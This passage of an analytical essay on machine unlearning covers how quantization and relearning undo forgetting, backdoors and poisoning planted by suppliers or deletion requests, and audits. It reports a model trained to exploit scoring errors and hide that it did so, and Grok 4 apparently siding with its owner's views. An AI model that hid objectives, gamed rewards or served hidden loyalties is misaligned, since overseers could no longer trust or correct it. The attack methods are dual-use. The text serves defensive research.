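ignoring the weights' signs when finding the largest. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 30 to 33. With 8 bits, the rounded values are 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change survives. With 4 bits, both become 25 and the change disappears.

Some changes survive rounding. A weight that moves from 36 to 39 crosses a rounding boundary, so its 4-bit value jumps from 25 to 50. But if the weights are spread evenly, only about 12% of changes of size 3 would cross a boundary. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to avoid damaging the model, so after rounding, the unlearned model may closely resemble the original.

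Zhang and colleagues used the news articles and Harry Potter books from MUSE. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage from the books matched the real text. Two of the methods penalize changes to the model's predictions on the material to be kept.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | Not given | 13.6 |
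| Gradient ascent with the penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with the penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model shows that rounding doesn't create knowledge of the books. Gradient ascent alone seems to withstand rounding, but only because it destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep.

Across the methods that tried to preserve other knowledge, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4-bit precision. These percentages are relative to the original model at the same precision, and they include text that a model could predict without having seen it. By the same calculation, a model retrained without the news articles would appear to retain 54% of the original model's ability to recite them at 4-bit precision. The results for the books are better evidence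 that the unlearning had failed, because the retrained model's figure is only 16%.

More elaborate ways of rounding to 4 bits gave similar results on the news articles. The researchers' remedy, SURE, makes larger changes to fewer parts of the network. It trains only the parts with the largest gradients on the forget set, at a learning rate 5 to 20 times MUSE's usual one. For gradient ascent with the penalty, SURE lowered the 4-bit score on the books from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the 4-bit score on the material to be kept from 51.3 to 35.5. With another version of gradient ascent, a truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

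Developers should therefore test an unlearned model at every precision people are likely to use. This takes little computation and, unlike a relearning test, can't teach the model anything.

### What internal signals add

A tester with the weights can also examine the signals inside the network while it processes a question. For example, the tester might train a linear probe to identify which of four answers is correct from those signals. If the probe succeeds on facts it wasn't trained on, the model still computes something about the answer, even if it never gives that answer.

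A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, although people have extracted hazardous information from those models with carefully worded prompts. RMU scrambles the signals that a probe reads. The weights, which the probe doesn't read, may still hold knowledge that would shape those signals again after a little fine-tuning.

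Internal signals are more useful for explaining why knowledge returns. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the signals of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. They analyzed them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the signals vary most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest.

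Unlearning had mostly changed the signals along the dominant directions. Relearning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, while it reversed much less of the change along the minor directions. With some simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this:

share reversed = 1 − exp(−c × variance × steps)

Here c is a constant, and the variance is that of the signals along the direction. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 3% along the second. Dominant directions reflect what many texts have in common, so training on almost any similar text tends to restore them.

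### Training a model to resist relearning

Several methods try to make forgetting survive further training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which researchers adapted for unlearning in 2025, looks for weights where the model would still have forgotten even if someone changed them slightly. In place of the loss at the current weights w, it minimises

the largest value of loss(w + d), for any change d no longer than a chosen limit

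This takes roughly twice as much computation per step, because the program must first find the worst small change and then correct for it.

The paper that introduced this use of SAM reported consistent gains on WMDP and MUSE, but Lee and colleagues later found that the protection weakened considerably when they extended relearning from 40 steps to 500. Xiao and colleagues also found only small, inconsistent improvements, often with some loss of general ability. One plausible reason is that a long fine-tuning run can move the weights well beyond the small changes that SAM protects against.

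Tamper-resistant training more directly prepares a model to withstand fine-tuning. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. According to Deeb and Roger, TAR's developers showed that it is vulnerable to fine-tuning with small adapters such as LoRA. A related method, RepNoise, adds noise to the network's signals for harmful text. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model from its developers, trying many learning rates and training lengths, and it reached the same accuracy on held-out questions as the original model did after fine-tuning.

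A defence can easily look stronger than it is, because further training may fail to break it at one learning rate but succeed at another. An attacker needs to find only one setting that works, so a claim of resistance means little unless the tester has searched widely for settings that break the defence.

Xiao and colleagues based minor component unlearning (MCU) on the pattern they had found in the signals. MCU removes the dominant directions from the signals before calculating the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts mainly on the minor ones. Because MCU modifies a base method, the researchers tried it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP layers to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. They also combined it with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients.

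They tested the results with Deeb and Roger's design, fine-tuning on 80% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and testing on the rest.

| Method | MMLU | Cybersecurity before relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

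On its own, MCU hardly helped RMU. Most of the improvement over older methods came from CIR, and MCU added to it. After relearning, the full combination scored 26.4% on biology questions, compared with 29.7% without MCU and about 25% for guessing. The full combination lowered MMLU scores by less than a percentage point in both fields.

Removing randomly chosen directions instead of the dominant ones gave almost no benefit on either subject, which supports the explanation. The results are among the best for a method that changes a finished model with so little loss of general ability. But Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the forgetting survives rounding, and they leave resistance to cleverly worded prompts for future work. Their formula also predicts that changes along minor directions come back slowly, so a longer attack might recover more, although they argue that even unlimited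 training could not reliably reconstruct them.

### Distillation into a fresh network

In the experiment with English and Korean, the student that started from random weights was as slow to learn Korean as a model that had never seen it. Lee and colleagues based a method on this result. A developer first applies ordinary unlearning to a model, then trains a new network with random weights, the student, to reproduce the first model's probabilities for the next token. This process is called distillation, and the first model is the teacher.

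Knowledge that stays hidden in the teacher's weights doesn't affect its predictions, so a student trained to match those predictions doesn't learn it. The training text can therefore include the unwanted subject. When the student is trained on Korean sentences, it learns the uninformative predictions of a teacher that has "forgotten" Korean, not which word actually comes next. This means the developer doesn't have to find and label every Korean document, as data filtering would require.

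The researchers tried this with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which evens out predictions on unwanted text. In every case, the student resisted relearning much better than its teacher, and in some cases it did about as well as a model trained on filtered data. But the student also picks up the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and 62% on the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt. The RMU student was also less robust than the MaxEnt student. Testing the teacher with questions is therefore still useful, because the student can learn anything the teacher's answers reveal.

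Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them completely:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 and then moves up or down by a small random amount. Distillation from the undamaged copy restores the abilities worth keeping. A larger α removes more of what was hidden but makes the repair take longer.

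At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. If the same proportions held for a frontier model such as Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million to train, UNDO would cost about $290–390 million. But many companies already distil their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them, unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost.

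These results come from small models and from subjects that are easy to separate, such as English and Korean. In a more realistic test, the researchers removed the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests from Gemma 2 2B. UNDO again slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on, but a longer run is needed to test this.

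### Knowledge that a model can work out or read

Even if unlearning removes knowledge perfectly from the weights, the model can still read and reason, so a prompt can bring that knowledge back. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" and argue that it limits what unlearning can achieve when the aim is to stop a model from doing something harmful.

Their illustration is a small world with three animals. A cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The model still has the concepts "cat", "striped" and "big", so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" as well, but then the model would also lose the concept of a zebra.

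The same could happen with a bomb. A model that has never seen the word "bomb" could still help someone make one if it knows enough chemistry and the user describes a substance with the right properties. The user supplies the missing information, as when someone pastes the clues to Keller's address into a prompt, and the model works out the rest from what it knows.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. They add that filtering has limits too, since a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. If a model declines to explain one chemical recipe among many, a malicious user can also learn from the refusal which one is worth pursuing.

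Shumailov and colleagues present an argument without experiments, and they don't say how much help a given model would need. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, which supports the simplest version of the claim. Working out a dangerous procedure from general chemistry is much harder than reading one, but as models get better at reasoning, developers can rely less on missing facts to prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave privacy out of their argument.

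Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who developed GRAM, argue that removal is worthwhile even if a model can learn the missing subject from its prompt, because supplying the material is never easier for an attacker than using a model that already knows it. The model might have to read millions of tokens of virology before it could help. A company that runs the model on its own servers could also notice such material in the prompt and step in before the model gave dangerous instructions.

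I find this reply convincing for models that stay on a company's servers, where the company can see an attacker's prompts. It is weaker for models that anyone can download, because nobody monitors those prompts. The attacker would still need some expertise to find the right material and recognise it. But if the material is public and the model can search the web, the model could do much of that work itself.

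## How override controls can be misused, and how to guard them

People can also use the tools for changing a trained model to damage it, spy on its training data or slant its answers. Some can only send deletion requests, while others supply or own the model.

### Deletion requests that damage a model

Companies that offer deletion usually assume that people will ask them to remove only data the model learned from, and an attacker can exploit this by submitting altered data. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) altered between 10 and 100 training pictures and had an image classifier unlearn the altered versions, using gradient ascent or one of two variants. In the worst case, the accuracy of a classifier with ten categories fell to 3.6%, worse than guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, accuracy fell to 0.4%. These attacks required access to the model's weights,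 but attackers who could only ask for the model's loss on pictures of their choice still reduced accuracy to 8.5% and 1.3%, respectively.

Huang and colleagues also tried six ways of checking requests, but none could stop slightly altered pictures without severely hampering genuine requests. A provider that has kept its training data could use a submitted picture only to find the matching picture in that data, then unlearn the stored version. That should stop altered pictures, but not an attacker who planted data in the training set beforehand.

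An unlearning request can damage a model even when the requester means no harm. Gradient ascent makes the largest updates for answers to which the model already assigns low probability, so a request to remove something the model has barely learned can change the weights a lot while removing very little. *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes this mismatch between forget sets and what a model has memorised, and reports that it degrades the model's overall performance.

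The number of requests matters too. *FIT to Forget* (2026) considers an attacker who sends a rapid stream of them so that repeated updates degrade the model. Marchant and colleagues (2022) described an earlier attack that wastes the provider's computation. The attacker plants data that makes certified removal use up its error allowance sooner, so the provider has to retrain far more often. Providers can limit both attacks by capping requests and handling them in batches.

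A harder case is a request that looks legitimate and names only things the provider is willing to delete. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li and colleagues chose entities whose internal signals overlapped with those of a target, then had the model unlearn them. Another language model scored its answers about the target from 0 to 1. Across three subjects, the targets' scores fell by 0.33–0.57 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.15–0.36 in Qwen2.5 7B, although no request named the targets. The average fall across all tests was 0.331, compared with 0.052 for requests to unlearn the same number of random entities. The attack also worked, usually less well, when the researchers chose the entities by examining a smaller model from the same family.

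Their defence checks each request for overlaps with a list of protected entities, allows the unlearning, and then retrains the model on the damaged entities. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores on general facts.

| Entities | Original model | After unlearning by gradient ascent | After the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, never named in a request | 0.842 | 0.498 | 0.800 |
| Named in the request | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.590 |
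| Unrelated | 0.760 | 0.588 | 0.687 |

The defence restored most of the model's knowledge of the targets, but it also brought back nearly half of what the deletion had removed. That would not be adequate for a provider that had promised to delete those entities.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that people send only a short identifier, such as a name, and that the provider build the forget set itself. This prevents attackers from submitting doctored text and makes requests easier to audit. It wouldn't stop the attack by Li and colleagues, which needs only names. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes requests designed to change both a model's written reasoning and its final answer, so someone who checks the reasoning may not notice the error.

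### Poisoned data that deletion activates

An attacker can also plant data that has no effect until the provider deletes part of it. For example, a model might predict the average of its training values, 2 and 4. An attacker contributes 9 and −3, which leaves the average at 3, so the provider notices nothing. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the −3, and the prediction rises to 5. The law may require this deletion, and retraining from scratch without the −3 would also give 5.

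Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Poison*, showed how an attacker can use a deletion request to make an image classifier mislabel a particular picture. The attacker first adds two groups of slightly altered pictures to the training data, with labels that still look correct to a person. One group, the poison, trains the network to make the mistake. The other, the camouflage, cancels that effect until the attacker has it deleted. In their example, a social media company trains a filter for indecent images. Just before an election, an attacker requests a deletion that makes the filter accept one compromising picture of a politician.

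In tests on small colour photographs, each group was as large as 0.6% of the clean data. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time in four kinds of network and about 30% of the time in two others. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Even the lower rate is worrying because attackers can practise on their own computers. If one attempt in five works, ten attempts have about a 90% chance of at least one success.

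The attack needed the gradients of a trained model, which outsiders rarely have. *ReVeil* (2025) removes this requirement. Its attacker prepares the data without access to the provider's model and later requests deletion like any other user. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) checked whether deleting the camouflage really activates a backdoor, by unlearning the same number of ordinary pictures for comparison. This lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so general damage doesn't explain the activation. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) extends the idea to networks that learn from graphs, such as maps of who knows whom. A deletion request must name a person or link already in the graph, so the attacker adds some first.

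Verifying that the provider retrained honestly doesn't prevent the attack, because honest retraining triggers it. Deleting everything the requester contributed would remove the poison along with the camouflage, unless the attacker submitted the two from separate accounts. It is better to stop the attack before training, and Di and colleagues accept that defences against the underlying poisoning technique may also work against their attack.

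### What a deletion reveals

Deletion can also expose the data of the person who asked for it. Someone with copies of the model from before and after the deletion can compare them, and the difference comes from the deleted data. For example, suppose a model predicts the average of three values, and its prediction falls from 3 to 1.5 when one value is deleted. The three values added up to 9 and the remaining two add up to 3, so the deleted value was 6.

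Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that the same reasoning works for linear models with many inputs. For these models,

S × (weights before − weights after) = e × x

where x is the list of inputs in the deleted example, and e is its target minus the retrained model's prediction. S is a table that summarises how the inputs vary together. Each entry multiplies two of the inputs and adds up the results over the original training data.

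In the toy model with two weights, for example, training on A, B and C gave the weights (2, 2). Suppose A asks for deletion. Retraining on B and C gives (4, 1), which fits both exactly. Subtracting the new weights from the old gives (−2, 1), which doesn't resemble A's inputs, (1, 0). But multiplying this difference by S, whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), gives (−3, 0), which is −3 times A's inputs.

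An attacker still has to find the −3. Most linear models have an extra input that is always 1, so the attacker can divide by the number that appears in its place. The attacker can also use that number to work out A's target. The retrained model predicts 4 for A, so an error of −3 means that the target was 1.

The attacker doesn't have S, but can estimate it from public data about similar people. Bertran and colleagues deleted pictures one at a time, retrained simple classifiers without them and reconstructed images that closely resembled the deleted ones. Ordinary attacks on a single simple model had done little better than guessing, so deletion exposed people who had been fairly safe while their data stayed in the training set.

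This attack requires both sets of weights and a single deletion between them. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) needed only the two models' output probabilities for a simpler task, which was to tell whether a particular person's record had been deleted. Even that can be sensitive if the model was trained on patients with one disease. They trained their own models, deleted records from them and taught a classifier to recognise the resulting change. On decision trees, the classifier ranked a deleted record above one that the model had never seen 89% of the time. An ordinary attack on the original model alone did so about 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

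### Later results on leakage

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found the same problem in language models. They fine-tuned two models on a set of texts, then fine-tuned fresh copies on the same set with a tenth of the texts removed. This is exact unlearning for the fine-tuning data. Their attacker knows the first half of a deleted text and tries to recover the rest by looking for words that are much more likely under the old model than under the new one. If the probability of "asthma" in a patient's record drops from 30% to 10%, the record probably contained that word.

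| Texts | Model | Recovered exactly with the new model | With the old model | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

An attacker can learn almost nothing about the deleted texts from the new model alone, so the deletion did work. But the attacker may be able to compare it with the old model. Anyone may have saved a copy of a model with public weights, and a customer of an online service may have stored the probabilities it returned. Comparing the two helps less when the old model has memorised the texts so well that the attacker hardly needs the new one.

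Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never requested a deletion. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dual-View Inference Attack* that a model stays confident about the examples it keeps, because it has memorised them, while its confidence about unfamiliar examples shifts more. A person who requests a deletion can use this difference to work out who else is in the training data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that using the models from both before and after unlearning improved such an attack on retained data by up to 12%. *WARP* (2025) reconstructs deleted data after approximate unlearning. The change in the weights mixes signals from deleted and retained examples, so the attacker first has to separate them.

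Chen and colleagues tested four defences. Reporting only the most likely answers with their probabilities didn't help, even when limited to one answer. Reporting only the label, temperature scaling (which adjusts how confident the probabilities look) and differential privacy all worked. Only differential privacy also limits what someone with both sets of weights can learn, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. Combining many deletions in one update makes each person's contribution harder to isolate, although Chen and colleagues' attack still worked on groups of deletions.

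Xue and colleagues point out that people need access to both models to check that a company has deleted their data, but the same access makes these attacks possible. An auditor bound to secrecy could compare the models for them.

### Models altered by a supplier

Most organisations download a large model or buy access to one rather than train their own, so they have to trust whoever handled it before them. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the risk with *PoisonGPT*. The company used ROME to edit GPT-J so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

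*BadEdit* (2024) used editing to plant backdoor triggers with as few as 15 examples, and *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) found that inserting a single biased sentence could make a model's answers on unrelated subjects more biased. Editing can also remove safeguards, since a small change to the weights is often enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

A supplier can plant a backdoor without any training data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) changed the weights of trained image classifiers by hand, making individual neurons act as logical operations such as "and" and "not". Their triggers worked at least 96% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 4%. They name three possible attackers: a contractor who trains models for others, someone who republishes a public model, and an employee with access to the weights.

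A supplier can also fake a deletion. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a supplier who makes a model unlearn some knowledge, announces that it complies with deletion requests, and hides a trigger in it that brings the knowledge back. Without the trigger, the model passes the standard unlearning checks and performs normally on everything else. To detect the hidden knowledge, a buyer would need the relearning tests from the previous section, which show only that the knowledge is present and can't identify who left it there.

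Detection of known editing methods has improved. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) detects rank-one edits by the mark they leave in the weights. It can often also identify the inserted answer and restore the original one without access to the original model. But an attacker who knows about the detector can choose another editing method. Hong and colleagues, for the same reason, expect no complete defence against handmade changes, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable. If a trusted copy of the original model exists, comparing the suspect file with it is much simpler and catches any change.

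### Owners and governments

A model's owner can change its behaviour directly. Elon Musk's company xAI changed its chatbot, Grok, several times in 2025, and the publicly known changes were to its instructions. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and promised to publish its prompts and require a review of every change. In July, Grok praised Hitler. The company blamed outdated instructions that an update to the surrounding software had restored for 16 hours.

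Instructions like these are easy to change and undo. Users can sometimes get a model to reveal them, as they did in February. A change to the weights is harder to see, and it stays in every copy of those weights.

Perplexity, an AI search company, made such a change in February 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, in line with Chinese rules that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Perplexity had experts list about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, collected 40,000 prompts about them and trained R1 to answer them. It published the result as R1 1776 and reported that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

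Many people would call this a correction, and Perplexity was open about it. But the same procedure with a different list of subjects would produce a censored model. The procedure may also have mostly hidden the old behaviour rather than removed it. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, 2025) found that refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 when they ran it with rounded weights. Rounding also undoes some machine unlearning.

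Governments can shape models through purchasing as well as censorship. In July 2025, an executive order required US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet part of this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. That disclosure would reveal an instruction like Grok's, but not a slant trained into the weights.

### Loyalties hidden from users

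A more serious worry is a model that secretly serves one person or group. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the head of an AI company, or an employee with enough access, could train this loyalty into systems that later work in a government or an army. If those systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

No released model appears to have a confirmed loyalty of this kind. The nearest documented case is much milder. In July 2025, when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said about them. Simon Willison, a software developer, found no instruction to do so in the system prompt. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company. Users could see the searches, and apparently nobody had planned the behaviour. Still, the case suggests that training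 can lead a model to favour its owner without any instruction in the prompt that someone could find and delete.

### Whether to have such controls at all

The first reason to have these controls is that some mistakes and attacks come to light only after training. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) considers a developer who has found only some of the poisoned examples in a dataset. Retraining without those examples, the usual gold standard, removed 40.68% of the poison's effect, because the undiscovered examples taught the model the same trigger again. An unlearning method that targeted the trigger removed 93.72%. Shankar and colleagues also treat unlearning as a security measure that a developer can apply once a model is in use, although it can't do much about invented facts that don't come from any particular training example.

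Every control is one more thing that people can attack or abuse. A deletion service lets strangers change the weights, and a planted key gives whoever holds it power over every copy of the model. Both can also make people trust a model more than they should.

Defenders of such controls can argue that owners already have this power. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, so refusing to build a control wouldn't have stopped xAI or Perplexity. This argument is good for procedures such as unlearning, but weaker for a planted key. Fine-tuning takes time, computing power and usually several colleagues, any of whom might object, while a person with a key can act alone in a second, on a model that belongs to someone else.

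A built-in shutdown command is easier to justify than a key that unlocks knowledge or changes opinions, because someone who steals the command can do little more than cause an outage. An outage can still be serious if hospitals depend on the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can turn them off instead.

### Split custody, signed weights and logs

If a control has to exist, no one person should be able to use it. Cryptographers solved part of this problem in 1979, when Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret among several people. Suppose the secret is 7. Draw the line y = 7 + 4x, and give three officers its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two officers can draw the line and read off the 7 at x = 0. One officer alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can start at any height. (Real schemes use remainders after division by a large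 prime number to make this exact.)

The organisation that manages internet domain names protects its most important signing key in a similar way, with at least three of seven trusted volunteers taking part in each ceremony. There is no comparable record for AI models. Splitting a trigger phrase would protect it only until its first use, because the officers have to put the whole phrase into a prompt, and anyone who sees the prompt can copy it. Splitting the authority to release a file or approve a change makes more sense. The Grok incidents of February and May are the clearest argument for this because, by xAI's account, one person's change reached the public without approval.

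Signing a model's weights helps users detect tampering that happens before the model reaches them. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if even one weight does, and signs it with a private key. Users can then check that they have the same file. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for this in 2025. A signature check would have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who expected EleutherAI's signature, but an impostor can sign files under a misspelled name. A signature also doesn't show what the developer did to the model before signing it. Hong and colleagues therefore suggest that contractors supply a cryptographic proof that they carried out the agreed training, but such proofs are still far too slow for the largest models.

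A log can record who requested each change, who approved it, which data they used and how the model performed before and after. The company needs to be able to add to the log but not rewrite it. Websites' security certificates already have public logs like this, and in 2015 Google used them to discover that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. The logs made the error hard to hide, though they didn't prevent it. A published prompt is a simple log of a model's instructions, but it helps only if it includes everything the software sends to the model, as xAI's trouble in July showed.

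If a deletion log contains Maria Keller's address, the company hasn't deleted it. Storing a fingerprint of the address isn't much better, because someone could compute the fingerprints of every address in the village and look for a match. Keeping an old copy of the weights so that auditors can check the deletion also creates a risk, because attackers need such a copy for the comparison attacks. A company should encrypt the copy, split the key, and destroy both once the audit is over.

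### Outside audit

The best evidence about audits comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring systems used to train it, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed.

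So an auditor who has only a chat window is at a serious disadvantage. The experiment was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the company handed over the training data and it contained clues. An owner who had planted a loyalty on purpose would remove the clues first. Auditors should watch the training as it happens, or at least receive logs that the owner couldn't rewrite. They also need the right to publish what they find, because an audit that only the owner can read doesn't help users.

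### Deletion in place of a switch

A developer can avoid the risk of a stolen key by deleting a removable module, such as one of GRAM's or REX's, before releasing the model, although fine-tuning may restore some of the knowledge. Someone may still hold the complete version, and split custody is much more useful for that file than for a secret phrase. The officers can keep the file encrypted, release it to one approved laboratory and record the release. If nobody has a good reason to use the deleted module, the officers should destroy the complete version.
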